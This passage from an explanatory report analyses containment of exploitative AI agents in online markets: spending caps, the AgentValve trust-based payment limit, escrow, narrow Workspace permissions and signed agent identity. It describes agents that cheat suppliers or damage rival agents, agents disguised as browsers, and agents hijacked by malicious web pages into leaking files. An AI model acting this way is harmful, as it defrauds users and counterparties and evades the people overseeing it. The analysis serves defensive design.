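Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, point out that selection continues after a model's training ends, because developers, customers and regulators keep choosing which models to use, copy or ban. They warn that competition could favor aggression, dishonesty or vengefulness, particularly where an agent's success depends on doing better than its rivals. Software can also change far faster than living things, because an owner can rewrite an agent's instructions or replace its components at any time.

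Owners could spread exploitation without wanting to. In the simulation by Willis and colleagues, users learn which model and instruction a peer uses and how much the peer earns, but not what its strategy does. Likewise, an owner might copy a purchasing agent that saves its user 10%, unaware that the savings come from cheating suppliers.

When exploiters spread by copying, removal has a threshold that it lacks when they arrive from outside at a steady rate. If copying adds 5% a month to the number of exploitative agents and the operator removes 4% a month, their number grows slowly. If the operator removes 6%, it shrinks toward zero. A small improvement in enforcement could therefore matter a great deal near the threshold and very little far above it.

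Developers also apply selection when they choose which version of an agent to release. Hammond and colleagues recommend testing agents against varied partners, including malicious ones. How developers score these tests also matters. A developer who puts six versions in one simulated market and keeps the top earner repeats the conditions under which selection favored Qwen. Running many markets with different mixes of agents and comparing each version's average earnings across all of them would make it harder for a version to win by damaging its own group.

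## Spending limits, permissions and verified identity for agents

Most of the defenses described so far work only after someone has recognized an exploiter, or at least a suspicious message, payment or add-on. Containment limits what an untrusted agent can reach or take, so it reduces harm even if nobody learns that the agent is dishonest. An owner who gives a purchasing agent a card with a $5 limit caps the damage whether the agent malfunctions or a seller deceives it.

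### What a spending cap does

The effect of a cap follows from a simple product:

expected loss per dealing = chance of meeting an exploiter × chance it succeeds × most it can take

If 2% of dealings are with exploiters, 30% of their attempts succeed and each successful attempt takes $5, a buyer loses 0.02 × 0.30 × $5 = 3 cents per dealing on average. A $1 cap on each dealing reduces this to 0.6 cents, even if every exploiter stays in the market. To get the same reduction by removing exploiters, an operator would have to prevent four fifths of the dealings with them.

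A cap can also lower the exploiter share by making exploitation unprofitable. The next table shows an exploiter's average profit per attempt in the same example if an attempt costs 50 cents or 1.5 cents, the price of a conversation in Squire's furniture-scam experiment.

| Most an exploiter can take | Buyer's expected loss per dealing | Profit if an attempt costs 50 cents | Profit if an attempt costs 1.5 cents |
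|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 3 cents | $1.00 | $1.485 |
| $1 | 0.6 cents | −$0.20 | $0.285 |
| 5 cents | 0.03 cents | −$0.485 | $0 |

A $1 spending cap would drive out exploiters whose attempts cost 50 cents each. To drive out exploiters that run on cheap software, the cap would have to be about 5 cents, which would also block most honest purchases.

Caps can also make buyers careless. In the inspection game, a cap that halved the $1 loss from being cheated would double cheating from 2% to 4%, and buyers would still lose 2 cents per purchase to checks and fraud combined. A cap is more useful if the operator keeps checking at a fixed rate, or if the cap is low enough to make cheating unprofitable.

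An agent needs a limit on its total spending as well as on each purchase. An agent that makes 1,000 purchases a day under a $1 cap could lose $1,000 in a day if one dishonest seller captured all its business. A daily limit of $20 would prevent that, but would also block legitimate purchases on a busy day. Neither limit restricts the total an exploiter can take from all buyers. A seller who steals 2 cents from each of 100,000 buyers makes $2,000 while staying far below every buyer's limits, and few victims would bother to complain.

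### How AgentValve turns trust into a payment limit

A fixed cap is the same for a seller that the buyer has used for months and one that appeared this morning. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes a limit that depends on trust. Like Anduin, it gives the links between agents limited capacity, but it uses them to refuse payments rather than to rank sellers.

Each link records how much one agent will risk on another. Suppose a buyer trusts a weather seller up to $10, and the weather seller trusts a map seller up to $6. The buyer wants to pay the map seller $5 but has never dealt with it. Software outside the blockchain looks for a chain of links with enough available trust to cover the payment, or several chains that can split it. A program on the blockchain then checks the proposed route, pays the seller and reserves $5 of trust on each link, all in one step. No other payment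 can use the reserved trust until the buyer reports on the service or a deadline passes.

| Stage | Buyer's trust in weather seller | Weather seller's trust in map seller | Buyer's trust in map seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the payment | $10 | $6 | $0 |
| Available while the payment is pending | $5 | $1 | $0 |
| Buyer is satisfied | $10 | $6 | $5 |
| Buyer is neutral or misses the deadline | $10 | $6 | $0 |
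| Buyer reports a bad result | $5 | $1 | $0 |

A satisfied buyer can pay the map seller directly next time. After a bad report, the reserved trust disappears for good. The seller received the $5 at the start, so the buyer doesn't get it back, and the report limits only later losses. The honest weather seller also suffers, since the buyer now trusts it with half as much.

New sellers have no links, so they pay a nonrefundable fee and receive trust equal to the fee from a "TrustRoot", one of a set of agents that the design assumes to be honest. A seller that pays $5 to enter, steals $5 and gets a bad report gains nothing.

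False identities don't raise the limit, for the same reason that unconnected customers don't raise a seller's score in Anduin. Suppose honest agents have two links, each worth $10, to an attacker's identities. Even if the attacker creates 10,000 more identities, any payment an honest agent makes to them has to cross those two links, so honest agents have at most $20 at risk in total at any moment. Zhang and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of identities.

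### What the AgentValve tests found

Zhang and colleagues built a trust network of 1,055 agents and 1,628 links from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. They added up to 10,000 false identities, and the amount at risk didn't change. Under two simpler policies, which set payment limits by the number or value of good reviews, the amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of false identities. The result mostly confirms the proof, and the size of the contrast reflects how the team set up the simpler policies.

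In the more informative test, the team measured how many payments the system would allow by trying to route one between each of 100 pairs of agents in each network. The payments on the Ethereum network were at most about $12.

| Trust network | Longest chain allowed | Most chains per payment | Payments allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum, 1,055 agents | 2 links | 1 | 13% |
| Ethereum, 1,055 agents | 6 links | 4 | 41% |
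| Ethereum, 1,055 agents | 10 links | 8 | 50% |
| Artificial, 8,192 agents | 6 links | 4 | 85% |
| Artificial, 8,192 agents | 10 links | 8 | 100% |

On the Ethereum network, 44% of the payments would have failed under any settings, because there was too little trust between the two agents. The artificial network did better because each agent had six links, compared with an average of about 1.5 in the real one. The test may exaggerate the problem for everyday use, because 87% of payments in the Ethereum data went to someone the payer had paid before, and most agent purchases are far smaller than $12. But newcomers would still fare worst, since the system works best between agents that have dealt with each other before.

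The fees are also high for small purchases. Allowing a payment over a single link costs about 4 to 21 cents on Ethereum, while the average x402 payment in Jin and colleagues' count was 5.5 cents. A feedback entry costs about 20 times as much on Ethereum as on Base. If AgentValve's fees were also 20 times lower on Base, they would be about 0.2 to 1 cent, which is still a lot for a two-cent forecast.

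### What the limit leaves out

The $20 in the example is the most that honest agents can lose at any one time, but their losses over a year could be much larger. A seller could deliver $100 worth of genuine forecasts that cost it $5 to produce. Its satisfied buyers would then trust it with another $100, which it could steal. A seller of digital goods can earn trust this way without spending much on the service.

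The system also depends on buyers noticing fraud before the deadline. If a buyer discovers only the next day that a forecast was invented, the seller's reserved trust may already have returned in full, and the seller can cheat again. If the buyer has meanwhile reported satisfaction, the seller's limit goes up. With a later deadline, buyers would catch more fraud, but honest agents' trust would stay reserved for longer.

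Dishonest buyers can falsely report bad results to destroy trust between honest agents, though they must first pay honest sellers to gain the trust this requires. With chains of up to ten links, each dollar they pay can destroy at most $9 of trust. Refunds could make the attack cheaper. Buyers can also block other people's payments by repeatedly reserving trust and letting the deadline pass. Zhang and colleagues suggest shorter chains and limits on simultaneous requests, but leave a fuller solution to later work.

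### Deposits and escrow

If a cheat can take T dollars before anyone stops it and has a probability k of forfeiting its deposit, the deposit has to be at least T/k to deter it. The forecast seller that could take $200 before its first bad rating would have to deposit at least $400 if half of such cheats were caught.

Honest sellers have to put up the same $400 deposit. At 10% interest, tying up that money costs $40 a year, which a busy seller would hardly notice. A hobbyist who sells 1,000 two-cent forecasts a year earns $20 and would not join. Someone also has to decide who forfeits a deposit, and a careless or corrupt judge could take one from an honest seller.

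Escrow holds a payment until delivery, so a seller can't take the money and disappear, but honest sellers have to wait for their income. If the hold lasts three days, a seller with sales of $1,000 a day always has $3,000 tied up.

The harder problem with escrow is deciding whether the seller has delivered. If any reply releases the money, a seller can get paid for an invented forecast. If the buyer decides, a dishonest buyer can use a genuine forecast and then refuse to pay. A human arbitrator who charged $5 per dispute would cost 250 times as much as the forecast. Escrow works better for larger purchases that are easy to check, such as a parcel with a tracking number.

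Deposits and escrow cover losses only up to the amount they hold. A two-cent refund doesn't help a farmer who loses a harvest because of a false forecast. A $400 deposit is also inadequate if a seller copies a company's customer list, and the company can't make the list secret again.

### Narrow permissions

Permissions can reduce the risk of such leaks by limiting which files and accounts an agent can use. Google now offers AI agents restricted access to Workspace, its office suite, which includes Gmail, Drive and Calendar. These connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI models to outside tools. Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026) announced on November 24 that the connections were generally available, with built-in user confirmations, activity logs and administrator controls.

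*Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* (Smith, 2026) reports that most developers' agents can use these servers to search, read and draft Gmail messages but not to send, reply to or forward them. In Drive, the agents can read and create files but can't move or share them. If one of these agents is hijacked, it therefore can't use the Gmail connection to send a stolen contract to a stranger.

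Honest users lose the same abilities. An agent can't revise a draft after its owner comments on it, so it has to write a second one and leave the first in place. It also can't share its reports with the team.

Even with these restrictions, an agent with access to both Gmail and Google Chat could read a secret in Gmail and pass it on through Chat, because the Chat connection lets agents send messages. To prevent leaks, an owner would have to control every way the agent can send information, including visits to outside websites. Asking the owner to confirm each risky action helps only while the owner reads the requests, and someone who sees 50 a day will probably start approving them without reading them.

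### How an agent can prove who runs it

Verified identity mostly affects the chance of meeting an exploiter, which is the first factor in the expected loss. A website normally identifies what kind of program is visiting by a label that the program supplies and can falsify. Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, adds a digital signature. The agent's developer publishes one key and keeps a matching key secret. The agent signs its requests with the secret key, and the website checks the signatures against the published key, so an impostor that copies the agent's name still can't produce a valid signature.

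Payment companies have introduced related schemes. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, uses signatures to show shops that an agent is approved. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, gives an agent a substitute for the customer's card number. A substitute that works only for one agent or up to a set amount can also limit losses. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from September 2025, adds signed records of what the customer authorized, which could help a bank tell a deceived agent from a customer who regrets a purchase.

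Few agents seem to prove their identity so far. *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports figures from Arkose Labs, which sells bot protection. Between July and September, 97.7% of the agent sessions that Arkose judged legitimate disclosed no verified identity. Meta's personal agent, Muse, looks like an ordinary Chrome browser to the sites it visits, and its sessions rose more than 30-fold in September. If Meta began signing Muse's requests, the share of sessions without a verified identity could fall quickly.

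Some honest agents also look like attackers. Arkose rated 96.8% of sessions from another agent, Instinct, as medium or high risk because the agent used techniques common among attackers, but it linked none of those sessions to an attack. Arkose judged 77.4% of all agent sessions legitimate. The remaining percentage doesn't estimate how many agents are exploitative, because one agent can have many sessions and the verdicts are Arkose's own.

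Ordinary bots also pretend to be AI agents. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an attack recorded by another security company, Cequence. In one week in October, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular consumer agent. All of them were failed sign-in attempts by criminals testing stolen passwords. That was about one and a half times the number of genuine agent visits Cequence counted across five industries that week.

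Cequence also found a genuine agent posing as a desktop browser on a phone company's website. Human customers took about two weeks to adopt a new browser version, while the agent's traffic switched almost completely in 48 hours. This suggested that one operator was updating all its machines at once. The agent signed in, looked at bills and put devices in shopping carts. Cequence judged the traffic harmless, and it continued under monitoring.

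Both security companies profit if good agents seem hard to tell from bad ones, and their customers aren't a random sample of websites. So their figures are better evidence that labels are unreliable than of how common either kind of disguise is.

Pogorelec reports Cequence's advice to judge visitors by what they do and save extra checks for payments and account changes. In a sample of 281,627 genuine agent visits, 85% involved only reading pages or comparing products, so checking the rest would affect about one visit in seven.

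Signatures would have exposed the false agent at the marketplace, but a criminal can also get a key and sign requests. A valid signature shows which key an agent used, not whether the agent is honest. Signatures make bans and bad ratings more effective only if the owner can't easily get another key. An honest agent hijacked by a malicious web page would still have a valid signature, so verified agents also need spending limits and narrow permissions.

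### The price of closing a market

A platform can go further and make agents use an access point it controls. According to Smith, Google's new terms require this from February 1, 2027, for any tool that "is or is driven by an AI Agent" and accesses Workspace. The terms forbid disguising an agent as an ordinary program, and Google can cut off tools or suspend accounts that break the rule. The system relies at first on developers declaring that their tool is an agent, so a dishonest developer has a reason not to declare it.

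The restrictions don't apply equally. Sending mail through the new connection requires partner access, and Google hasn't said who qualifies. Anthropic's connector for Claude is already advertised as able to send and forward messages. An independent developer's agent can't do this through the public connection, even if the user would allow it.

From April, large users will also have to pay 10 to 50 cents per 1,000 requests, according to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026). A million requests would cost between $100 and $500. That would hardly deter a thief looking for one valuable document, but it could be a serious expense for a free assistant. The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data* reports a backlash from business customers and developers, who complain that the controls could make agents harder to build.

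Whether approval is worth its costs depends on how much an exploiter could take. In the earlier example, an approval process that kept out 90% of exploiters would save buyers 2.7 cents per dealing. If less competition then raised the price of a $5 purchase by 1%, buyers would pay 5 cents more and be worse off. With a $1 spending cap, approval would save only about half a cent per dealing.

Approval is much easier to justify when no cap can limit the harm. If a leak of private files would cost $10,000, the expected loss at the same rates is $60 per dealing, and keeping out 90% of exploiters would save $54 of that. A market could therefore let anyone sell two-cent forecasts under tight spending limits, and require verified identity only from agents that want access to private files or large payments.

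Identity checks also reduce privacy. If an agent signs every request with a key unique to its owner, websites can combine their records and follow that person from one site to another. A signature that names only the agent's developer reveals less, but it doesn't help a site ban one dishonest customer among millions. Using a separate name in each marketplace, as Friedman and Resnick proposed, would avoid much of the tracking. Privacy problems remain even without a central operator, because AgentValve's trust links are public and competitors could use them to find a seller's customers.

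Gatekeepers also gain power over businesses that depend on access. Workspace has 4 billion users and 13 million organizations, according to *Deploying agents safely in your enterprise* (Thota and Calder, 2026). Parekh sees similar gatekeeping at Amazon, large banks, United Airlines and Salesforce, and regards Google's as an opening bid in a negotiation over who gets paid. Because Google also sells its own assistant, Gemini, it is deciding what its competitors' agents may do.

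Some of Google's terms clearly protect users. Developers may process Workspace data only for tasks the user has authorized, and must delete it when the user disconnects. Google can also set a 30-day limit on keeping indexes and user profiles built from that data, which reduces what a thief could steal but prevents an assistant from keeping a long-term memory of someone's mail. The ban on using the data to build a product that competes with Workspace is harder to defend as a security measure, since it applies even to developers who keep the data safe.
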